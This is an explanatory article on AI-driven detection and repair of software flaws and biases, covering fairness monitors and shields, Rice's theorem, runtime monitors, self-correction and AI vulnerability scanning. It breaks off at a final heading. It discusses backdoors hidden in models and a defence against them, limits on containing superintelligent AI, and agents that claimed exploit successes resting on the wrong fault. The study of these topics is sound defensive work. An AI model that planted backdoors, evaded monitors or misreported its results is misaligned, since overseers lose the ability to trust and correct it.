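# Can an AI system find and rewrite flaws or biases in other algorithms in real time?

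## What does it mean for one program to find and rewrite flaws in another?

In automatic repair, one computer program finds flaws in another and changes it to remove them. The idea is older than current AI. In 2003 Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, researchers at IBM, described computer systems that would configure, heal, optimise and protect themselves, and the software industry has used versions of that design since. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge collections of text and program code, allow repair programs to attempt a wider range of repairs because they can process source code, draft changes and write tests for them.

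The *target* is the algorithm under examination, and the *repair system* is the AI system that examines it and proposes or makes a change. Repair draws on three easily confused abilities: noticing a flaw, changing the algorithm, and knowing that the change was right. Security engineers already treat these as separate jobs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides work on software vulnerabilities into discovery, patching and exploitation. Exploitation is normally done by attackers, but defenders can also use it to test a fix, since if an attack that used to work now fails, that is some evidence that the fix worked.

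### Targets, flaws and oracles

What can be rewritten depends on the kind of program. Hand-written code is text, so a programmer or a language model can find the line that causes a fault and replace it. A trained decision model, such as a credit scorer or a classifier that screens job applicants, makes decisions using numerical weights fitted to past data. It usually has no line to correct, so changing its behavior means retraining it or adjusting its outputs. Language models and ranking systems, which order social media feeds and search results, also run on trained weights, but a correct text or ordering is much harder to define than a correct loan decision.

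The flaws also come in different kinds. A target may depart from its *specification*, a statement of what it is supposed to do. It may show *bias*, a difference in how it treats groups of people, as measured by a stated fairness metric. Or it may have a *manipulative objective*, a designed or learned goal that it achieves by steering people covertly or against their interests. Any target can have any of these flaws. For example, hand-written code can be biased, and a ranking system can crash.

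Finding a flaw in a program requires a way to tell whether its output is right. Software testers call this an *oracle*, and it can be a test's expected value, a reference program, a later outcome or a person. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains the term with a small function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns false for 1900, but confirming that requires the calendar rule (leap years are divisible by 4, except centuries not divisible by 400), which comes from outside the program. Most real programs have no such rule to check against, which testers call the oracle problem.

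There are substitutes for a specification, but each can miss some flaws. An oracle that treats the current code as correct will flag later changes but, as Mughal and Bilal point out, it accepts bugs that are already there. Crashes can be detected without a specification, but *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) describes how this can miss semantic faults that don't crash the program. A language model can also judge an output from what it learned in training. Just over half of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review reach a verdict without a specification. Their methods can therefore be used on undocumented code, but users have less evidence to cite when someone disputes the verdict.

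The oracle for bias is a statistic over many decisions, because no single output is right or wrong. It needs a fairness measure, a tolerance and a record of who belongs to which group. The choice of measure can reverse the verdict. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a company that hires a customer service team in a country with two official languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 speakers of language A and 20 speakers of language B apply, and the company hires half of each group. The acceptance rates are equal, so that measure shows no bias. But the team has 40 speakers of A and 10 of B, a difference of 60% of the team, which breaks a policy that limits the difference to 10%. The group record is sometimes missing, because data protection law may stop an organisation from collecting the sensitive attributes that the comparison requires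 (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

Identifying a manipulative objective requires another kind of evidence. A feed may put an angry post at the top because the user asked for political news or because anger keeps people scrolling, and the output is identical either way. An oracle would have to establish what the system is optimising and whether that conflicts with the interests of the people it steers. People disagree about those interests, and that disagreement is most of the problem in judging manipulation. Even for ordinary software, one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, according to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025).

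### From raising an alarm to rolling back

The shallowest intervention is a *monitor*, a program that watches the target's inputs and outputs and reports on a property without changing the target. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for fairness. The user specifies a condition with a tolerance, and the tool issues a warning once its running estimate violates that condition. The researchers ran it on moderation decisions that the Google Play Store had reported to a public EU database for December 2025. For Italian and English content, the automated share of decisions stayed above 90% all month. For German content, it often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers interpret the differences between languages as a possible sign of too few fluent human moderators. That may well be right, but confirming it would require investigation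 beyond the monitor's data.

A *shield* goes one step deeper. It is a program placed after the target that can override single decisions to keep a property true. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, also distinguish a monitor, which only estimates, from a shield, which can overwrite outputs. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield should step in only when the system would otherwise be sure to violate its specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the technique, shows that a shield needs the target's inputs and outputs, a rough model of the environment and a specification, but no knowledge of the target's inner workings. It therefore suits *black-box access*, where one can query a system and see its outputs but not its code, weights or training data. The fairness shield in the hiring example receives each candidate's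 language group, the classifier's recommendation and a cost for changing that recommendation, and then issues the final decision. The classifier itself remains just as biased, so the flaw returns if anyone removes the shield.

Adjusting a threshold changes many of the target's decisions at once. Many models produce a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, gives scores up to 10. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) counts anything above 6 as high risk. Raising that cut-off by one point would relabel only the defendants with a score of 7, without changing how the tool scores anyone. Retraining is a broader change because it alters the model's weights, so any decision may shift, including decisions that were fine before.

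A *patch* is a change to a program's code meant to remove a fault. It can be as small as one character or as large as a redesign, and it is what "rewriting an algorithm" most naturally suggests. For a trained model, though, a patch changes only the code around the weights.

Rolling back replaces the whole current version with an earlier one. It is the deepest intervention in that it discards every change made since, including good ones, though it is often also the quickest. It helps when a recent update introduced the flaw, but not when the flaw was there from the start, and it cannot undo decisions the faulty version has already made.

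### The repair loop

Engineers usually arrange these steps in a cycle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the standard design in their survey, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*. A managed system does the work that users care about, and a managing system around it monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge (hence the name MAPE-K). They find possible uses for language models throughout the cycle, from converting raw logs into structured records to reasoning about a fault and drafting a plan.

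For repair, it helps to divide the cycle into smaller steps: observing, diagnosing, proposing, checking, deploying and watching again. MAPE-K lacks the separate check. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) objects to this design because rules about what a component may do can't be enforced if it both plans and carries out changes. It argues that planning and execution must be separated when the planner's output is probabilistic, and proposes a deterministic validation layer between them. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the leap-year function shows what the check is for.

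Suppose a programmer wrote the leap-year function to test only whether the year divides by 4. Someone notices that it returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year. The diagnosis is that the code lacks the rule about centuries. A repair system might propose a line that returns false for 1900, which would make the failing test pass but leave 2100 wrong. Excluding every year that divides by 100 would fix both 1900 and 2100 but break 2000, which the original function handled correctly. A correct patch has to exclude years that divide by 100 unless they also divide by 400.

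If 1900 is the only test, all three are *plausible patches*, meaning they pass the available tests whether or not they are correct. A *correct patch* removes the cause of the fault and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. CSET describes this problem in security work as "patch the exploit", a fix that blocks one route to a vulnerability and leaves the others open. A *proof of concept*, an input that demonstrates a fault by triggering it, will then stop working even though the fault is still there. CSET cautions that the absence of a successful exploit does not prove a program secure. Watching also has to resume after deployment, because live use brings inputs that no test included.

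### What "real time" means

A shield has to act before the target's output takes effect, which in an online system often means within milliseconds. Code repair takes minutes or hours. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported that a patch took 45 minutes on average in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch bugs automatically. A company would normally add its own review and release process before such a patch reached users.

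Evidence of bias is slower, and computing power is not the reason. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents monitors that update their estimate and its margin of error after every observation, some of them with very little work. The trouble is that the margin shrinks slowly. In the simplest setting it is

ε = √(σ² · ln(2/δ) / 2t)

where t is the number of observations, σ is the width of the range in which the measured quantity can lie, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, σ is 2 (the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1) and each observation uses one decision from each group. Knowing the gap to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 740 decisions per group. A lender that decides 20 applications from each group per day would wait 37 days. The bound is cautious, and the usual textbook approximation needs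 about 190 per group, or ten days. Large gaps show sooner. In the 2025 study by Baumeister and colleagues, a simulated company accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, and the monitor raised a steady alarm from around the 85th time step.

Some fairness measures also compare predictions with later outcomes, so a monitor cannot apply them until those outcomes are known. COMPAS, for example, predicts reoffending within two years. When the same researchers replayed Florida records from 2013 and 2014 through their monitor, it could not assess fairness for the first two years, but then detected the unfairness in less than a month. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls such a wait the blind period and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months or years in clinical settings. He tested whether indirect indicators could detect changes during this period,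 using about 590,000 transactions and artificial changes. The indicators caught every shift in the kind of transaction coming in, but missed a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same as before. The test used only one dataset, but theory predicts this miss because nothing observable had changed.

Demographic records can also lag. In a nationwide health dataset, *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that this information arrived late for nearly three in four patients, with the worst distortions at the level of states and individual practices. Commercial tools run on a schedule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports, for example, that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recomputes its bias measures on scheduled windows of live data. A product that corrects bias "in real time" is therefore likely to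 override outputs quickly but rely on evidence that arrives slowly.

### How reliability multiplies

The steps of the loop also compound. Imagine a repair system that faces 1,000 flaws; the rates here are invented for illustration. It finds 90% of them, which is 900. Of its repairs to those, 60% are correct, which leaves 540. Of the correct repairs, 95% deploy cleanly, and 513 flaws end up fixed:

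0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

So a system that detects 90% of flaws fixes about half of all the flaws present. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 57%, while raising the rate of correct repairs from 60% to 90% would bring it to 77%. Each rate applies only to the flaws that made it through the previous step, and flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to fix, so it is risky to combine a detection rate from one study with a repair rate from another. Flaws are also lost between steps in practice. In DARPA's final, the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43.

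The 51% figure doesn't account for harm caused by the repair process. In the example, 360 flaws received a wrong repair, and some of those repairs will be plausible patches that replace a known fault with an unknown one. False alarms can also lead to changes in correct code. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, and at 75% precision, the 900 real flaws would come with 300 false ones. A second pass over the 487 remaining flaws, at the same rates, would raise the share of flaws fixed to about 76%. But the repair system would have to identify which flaws remain, and a flaw behind a plausible patch looks fixed.

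## Is there a general test for flaws, and what can be enforced without one?

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a flaw remains, as the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. This limit applies to large language models too, however capable, because a model running on a computer is an algorithm. A repair system therefore has no general test to stop it from mistaking a plausible patch for a correct one.

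### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether it returns true for exactly the leap years. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer, correctly and in finite time, whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-statement, which a simple search can answer.

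The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the halting test to itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the test predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts a loop. The test would then be wrong about that program whichever result it gave.

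Rice's theorem follows by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a function identifies leap years correctly. To find out whether a program A stops on an input i, they would write a new function that takes a year, runs A on i, ignores the result, and applies the full calendar rule to the year. If A stops, the new function is right about every year. If A runs forever, the new function never answers. Applying the test to the new function's code would therefore reveal whether A stops on i, which no algorithm can do in general.

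The same construction works for other software, such as payroll, and a similar one works for the question of whether two programs behave identically. That question matters for repair because a correct patch must leave intended behaviour unchanged, and no general procedure can confirm that the old and new versions agree wherever they should.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that accepts every program, always answers and is always right. Dropping any of these requirements makes useful tests possible.

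One option is to limit which programs the test accepts. If a program has a limited number of possible states, a tool can explore all of them, a technique known as model checking. Every real computer meets this condition because its memory is finite, but a single kilobyte can hold 2^8192 different contents, a number with almost 2,500 digits. Trained classifiers also fall outside the theorem. A standard neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations for each input, but it may have too many possible inputs to test. A credit model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible applicants, so a tester could try them all. With 300 such inputs, the possible applicants would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

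Another option is an analyser that can answer "unknown" or that errs on one side only. An analyser that flags everything it cannot prove correct will miss no faults, but it will raise false alarms. One that reports only the faults it can demonstrate will raise no false alarms, but it will miss other faults. Ordinary testing is of this second type. Running the faulty leap-year function on 1900 exposes the error, but no number of correctly classified years can prove the function right for all years.

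Programmers can also write software in a form that is easy to check. Many programming languages reject code that breaks their typing rules, including some code that would have run without trouble. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a more ambitious version called proof-carrying code. The supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys a stated policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take great effort, and a repair system could in principle attach one to a patch.

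### Does the argument extend to AI?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The researchers consider a controller that receives the AI's program and its input, the state of the world, and allows the program to run only if the run will not harm anyone. They show that no such controller can exist by constructing a program that first runs an arbitrary program T and then does something explicitly harmful. This program does harm if and only if T stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

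The argument so far applies Rice's theorem to harm instead of leap years, and it implies nothing about any particular AI. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that real systems are not arbitrary programs and that engineers only need to judge the one they have built. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, and that its input is as complex as the world. If that is right, judging a single AI still runs into the halting problem, because its input could include any program. They accept that engineers can formally verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change.

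Even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse, which supports their argument. Their example is the busy beaver, the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, and when the paper came out, about 40 machines with just five working states had still not been resolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So a problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved for a particular class of programs with enough work, though this case took decades and the programs were far simpler than any phone app.

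The impossibility proof itself is easier to get around. It assumes that programs can run with no time limit. Whether a program does harm within its first billion steps is decidable, since one can simulate those steps in isolation, although testing an AI that acts in the world would also require simulating the world. The paper also defines containment as blocking harmful runs and allowing all others. A controller that blocked some harmless runs as well would not meet this definition, but it would still protect people.

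The constructed example also has a gap, because the harm in it is a single, explicit operation. A program that monitors the run could prevent the harm every time by stopping the run just before that operation, without predicting whether the run would get that far. Outside the example, nobody can list a powerful AI's harmful operations so neatly, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

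### What watching a run can enforce

Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a target and halting it. Purely observing monitors like FairMon can't halt the target, so "halting monitor" is a clearer name for his kind. He proved that a halting monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, because it has access only to the steps of the current run so far. This means that each run must be evaluated on its own, later steps can't make up for a violation, and any violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

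One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Until then it allows every action, and afterwards it halts the program at the first attempt to send. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that a seller must deliver once a customer has paid. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver, so the seller can still break the rule by doing nothing.

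Monitors also cannot enforce policies that compare several runs. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, and the monitor never observes that run. Some questions about bias require the same kind of comparison, such as whether a rejected applicant would have got the loan as a member of another group. But fairness shields can enforce a cap on the running gap between two groups' acceptance rates, because that gap depends on only one observable stream of decisions.

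A monitor that works by halting its target cannot enforce every safety property. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the target does not stop the clock. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds. This method is therefore poorly suited to guaranteeing response times, which matter a great deal in live systems. The monitor must also see every relevant action, and the target must be unable to tamper with the monitor. A program may have many ways of sending a message, some obscure, and the rule covers only those its author thought of.

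Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, study monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an *edit automaton* can do both. They require that the monitor's output obey the policy and that the monitor preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it.

How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly one reads the second requirement. Suppose a monitor must let through each allowed action before it looks at the next one. Then, for a program that may perform its actions in any order, all of these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties, just as a halting monitor does, because a monitor cannot undo an alteration if the run later turns out to have been legal.

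If the monitor may delay actions, edit automata can enforce any policy that a computer can evaluate on the actions of a single run. They hold back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, and then release them together. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where anyone who takes some apples must pay for the same number, in either order. If a customer takes five apples, a monitor that can only suppress actions must either allow the action and risk that the payment never comes, or drop it and risk spoiling an honest purchase. An edit automaton withholds the action, waits for the payment and then emits both. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

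A monitor that holds back actions causes delay, and some actions cannot wait. A program that requests the contents of a file usually cannot continue until it gets them, so the monitor cannot hold back the request. Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor may be too slow for a real-time system, or unable to insert an action because it lacks a password or secret key.

Ligatti and colleagues cite other researchers' work implying that runtime monitors with access to the source code can enforce strictly more properties than analysis before the run. A monitor deals only with the run that takes place, while an analyser has to determine what would happen in every possible run.

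### Checking and correcting single answers

"Never return a wrong answer" is a safety property, but a monitor can enforce it only if it has a way to tell whether an answer is right. For some functions, this takes little computation. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the idea of a program checker, which judges a program's answer to one particular input without determining whether the program is right in general. Rice's theorem does not rule out this narrower task. For instance, a checker can test a division by multiplying the result by the divisor, and a sorted list by confirming that the entries are in order and are the same as before.

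A second program written for the same task would make a poor checker, because its programmer may have made the same mistake. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that the field therefore requires the testing program to run faster than any correct program for the function, not counting its calls to the program being tested, so that it cannot simply compute the function again.

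Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, went further and showed how to get right answers out of a faulty program without repairing it. The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all x and r. Rearranging gives

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

so one can calculate the answer for x from the answers for two other inputs. Take f(x) = 7x with remainders modulo 101, meaning that one keeps only what is left after dividing by 101. Suppose that program P computes this function but errs on 5% of inputs, including 20, where the right answer is 39. Running P on 20 again would only repeat the error. The corrector instead picks a random r, say 50, and computes P(70) − P(50) = 86 − 47 = 39. It never runs P on 20 at all.

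Because r is random and evenly spread over the possible inputs, x + r is too. Each of the two calls therefore has a 5% chance of hitting a bad input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 10%. Now repeat this 15 times, with a new r each time, and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 tries are wrong, and at a 10% error rate the probability of that is

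Σ C(15, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(15−k) ≈ 0.00003, summed over k from 8 to 15

or about 3 in 100,000. The cost is 30 calls to P instead of one. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006), in *Lecture 2*, prove that the method works for error rates up to one in eight, where a single try is still right at least three times in four.

All of this assumes that P is right on most inputs. A self-tester can establish that without reference answers by picking random pairs of inputs and checking whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). But a high pass rate doesn't guarantee that P is mostly right. Rubinfeld and Chronis give an example by Coppersmith of a function that passes this check for seven pairs in nine, although the nearest linear function agrees with it on only a third of inputs. A program that always returns 0 would pass every time, so Warmbrand's tester for remainders also checks that raising the input by one raises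 the answer by one. His tester for modular multiplication will very probably pass a program that errs on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fail one that errs on at least 1 in 16. Between those rates, it may pass or fail the program.

Most software lacks the structure that these methods need. Warmbrand's list of suitable functions includes multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials, all of which obey exact algebraic laws. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) reports that researchers designed checkers and correctors for specific functions, using the particular properties of each. No equation derives the right loan decision for one applicant from the right decisions for random others. Many programs also send messages or move money, so running them 30 times to get one answer would have unwanted effects.

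Having some structure is not enough for self-correction either. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so one could try to correct the last section's faulty leap-year function, which only tests whether a year divides by 4, by running it on 2300, 2700 and 3100 instead of 1900. It would give the wrong answer for all three, even though it errs on just 3 years in every 400, far below the 5% in the linear example. Self-correction works when the other inputs are spread widely enough that most of them avoid the errors.

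### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

Some flaws are deliberate, and under standard cryptographic assumptions they can be hidden in a model so that no efficient test finds them. Unlike Rice's theorem, this limit applies even to models that always finish running.

A defender may still be able to remove such behaviour. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is accurate overall, but the vendor has secretly arranged for it to clear certain people. Such hidden behaviour, which the developer controls, is called a backdoor.

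The defence builds on self-correction. To get a clean answer for one tax return, the defender queries the model on random inputs that are mathematically related to that return, each of which looks like an ordinary case, and combines those answers instead of relying on the model's answer to the return itself. The vendor can corrupt the answer for a chosen person, but corrupting the answers to most ordinary cases would ruin the accuracy that the buyer can measure. An older defence, randomised smoothing, queries inputs close to the original one. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that it fails against backdoors because a vendor can corrupt the answers to all of those nearby inputs without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

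Their guarantee is that the cleaned output will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The defender never learns whether it did. The defender needs only black-box access and doesn't have to trust the vendor, but must know something about the *ground truth*, the real relationship between inputs and right answers. For the method that cleans one answer at a time, the ground truth must be close to a linear or polynomial function. A second method produces an entire clean model but takes more computation. It requires a ground truth with yes-or-no answers that is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one in which a few simple patterns in the inputs carry much of the information. Shallow decision trees qualify, as do functions that depend on only a few inputs. Cleaning must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could just train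 one.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. Nobody has shown that the right answers in tax screening follow such a simple function, let alone good replies from a language model. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a cleaned answer can still be wrong for a particular person. If the ground-truth labels come from past decisions that treated two groups differently, a cleaned model that matches those labels will reproduce the difference.

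## How well do AI systems find faults in software?

AI systems now find faults in widely used software faster than people fix them. By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could use) to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). No detector can be right about every program, so a detector's usefulness depends on how many faults it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

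### Reading code and running it

Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical tool marks where outside input enters a program and which operations could do damage, such as deleting a file. It then reports any path that connects the two without a check in between. Static analysis covers code that rarely runs, but it has to approximate what the program will do, so it also flags paths that no real run could take.

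Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reached new parts. According to *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026), Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, launched in 2016, had helped to find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by August 2023. Every crash comes with the input that caused it, which gives the developer a proof of concept. Fuzzers have difficulty finding faults that require a very particular input. If the faulty code runs only when a 32-bit number has one exact value, a random guess has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of triggering it.

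Preparing a program for fuzzing takes skilled work, and language models can now do some of it. OpenAI reports that engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to build a fuzzing setup in less than a day, a job they estimated would take at least several weeks by hand.

Language-model agents look for faults by both reading code and running it. Aardvark, which OpenAI announced in October 2025, is an early commercial example. *OpenAI Unveils Aardvark* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the agent first drafts a threat model, an account of what the project's security is meant to achieve. It then searches the code's history and each new change for faults that matter under that model. When it finds a possible fault, it tries to trigger it in an isolated environment, and a coding model drafts a patch for a person to review.

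Later systems split this work among many agents. One example is NOVA, which Zou's team built at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some of its agents review code, some write proofs of concept, some replay each proof in a clean environment, and others try to refute the finding. Zou reports that a single model told only to find vulnerabilities produces too much noise and misses whole classes of them. NOVA therefore breaks the job into narrow questions, such as whether data from a user can reach a database query. Static analysis tools work on the same questions, but a language model can also use comments, names and documentation.

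### Faults that don't cause a crash

A web shop might have a function that takes an invoice number, checks that the user is logged in and returns the invoice. A customer who enters someone else's invoice number then gets that person's invoice. A fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect this, because nothing crashes. Whether this is a fault depends on the specification. The same code would be correct in an accounting department where every employee may read every invoice.

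A language model can look for clues about what the programmer intended. For example, the functions for orders and addresses may compare the user with the owner, or the documentation may describe invoices as private. This is the oracle problem again, because the model has to guess the missing specification from the surrounding code and documentation. The guess will often be good, but the team that runs the software may have had a reason for the exception.

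NOVA's results suggest how much this ability matters. Zou classes only 557 of its 14,090 findings as memory or calculation errors. Even including faults that exhaust a system's resources, fuzzers could plausibly find only 1,121, or 8%. Many of the others are access-control faults like the one in the web shop. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* explains that in such cases the software checks who the users are but not whether they may do what they ask.

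That 8% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all software faults that cause crashes. Memory errors cluster in C and C++ programs, and only 39 of NOVA's 3,915 projects were in those languages. Years of fuzzing had presumably also removed many crashing faults from popular projects before NOVA examined them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions and that 100 of them are flawed. A detector catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 real alarms and, since 5% of 9,900 is 495, another 495 false ones. Its precision is

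90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

so about 85% of the 585 alarms are false, although the detector classifies 95% of all functions correctly. Sound functions outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them swamps the real finds.

Now let the system try to trigger each suspected fault by running the code. Say that it succeeds for 80% of the real faults and mistakenly records a success for 1% of the false alarms (both rates are invented). It then reports 72 real faults and about 5 false ones:

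72 / (72 + 5) ≈ 0.94

A reviewer who needs half an hour per report would finish in 39 hours instead of 293. But the system dropped 18 real faults that it had found, because it couldn't trigger them.

Precision also falls as the code improves. If developers fix 90 of the 100 faults and run the same detector again, it will raise about 9 real alarms and 500 false ones, a precision below 2%. Running the code to confirm each alarm would raise precision to roughly 60%. This confirmation step therefore becomes more important each time a repair system rescans the same code. Without it, most of the system's changes would be to functions that already work.

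Running the software confirms less when the suspected fault is a missing permission check, because a test can prove that one customer can open another's invoice but not that the shop's rules forbid it.

Unconfirmed reports of faults have already harmed open-source projects, whose maintainers, often unpaid, have to read every one. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty, which paid for reports of vulnerabilities, because they were getting more and more poor AI-generated ones, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. In April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that he was no longer getting such reports and was receiving ever more good ones, almost all written with AI help, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). Better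 models probably explain part of this change, but so might the end of the bounty, which had rewarded people for sending in guesses.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026 OpenAI searched the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for faults that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Such faults are well suited to being confirmed by running code, because no kernel developer intends to give ordinary users full control. A test run in which an ordinary user gains it therefore shows that a fault exists.

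Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the total. A second group examined that code and listed 2,308 possible faults within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each fault in isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724, or 75%, in 30 hours. Other agents built 1,169 working attacks from the most promising faults. OpenAI then grouped attacks that relied on the same fault and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. OpenAI's own summary, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, puts the cost at $1.2 million and says the system generated a patch for each vulnerability.

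Some of the 584 candidates that the agents failed to trigger may still have been real faults. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of them resulted from faulty analysis by the model. If so, a system that discards whatever it can't reproduce may miss many real faults.

A successful attack also doesn't prove that an agent exploited the assigned fault. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them relied on a different fault. Those machines were vulnerable, but patching the assigned fault would not have stopped the attacks. OpenAI then tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each attack uses the assigned fault.

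OpenAI's own researchers review every attack and patch before it goes to the kernel's maintainers. There is less evidence from outside OpenAI, but the amount is growing. When the scan and the manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the faults had patches in the main kernel and another 43 had patches in staging, the step before that. Other people were reporting kernel faults at the same time, so some of these patches may have resulted from their reports rather than OpenAI's work.

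### Findings without an outside check

NOVA's count is much larger and harder to assess. Zou writes that the system confirmed all 14,090 findings by replaying proofs of concept, with no person involved until a final review. But Help Net Security points out that Unit 42 has not named any affected project, published any CVE (the standard public identifier for a vulnerability) or said when it reported any of the faults. Unit 42 says it is working with maintainers and clearinghouses for vulnerability reports. Outsiders cannot check NOVA's precision until those reports become public. The NOVA report also promotes a product that Palo Alto Networks sells as an answer to the problem.

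At least 85 of the vulnerabilities NOVA found were real, because Zou's team also found them in public records. Other people had published most of those two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. The small overlap with public records doesn't count against the rest, because public data omit vulnerabilities that someone has found but not yet disclosed, as Epoch AI, a research institute, notes about its own analysis.

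Just 82 projects, mostly large applications, account for 7,973 of the 14,090 findings, or 57%. Zou separately lists 4,141 cases in which an application can reach a vulnerable component it depends on, and 1,280 flaws in the components themselves. If the total includes the 4,141 cases, it counts many flaws more than once.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft filtered far more heavily. In a pilot called MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports. A filter of this kind normally removes duplicates and trivial faults as well as false alarms, so this share doesn't measure precision, but it does show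 that the companies thought few of the raw findings were worth a maintainer's time.

Patch the Planet, a joint programme of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, also puts engineers between the models and the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs but only 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports after the programme's first week on 19 projects. Many findings were still in private disclosure.

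### Glasswing and the backlog

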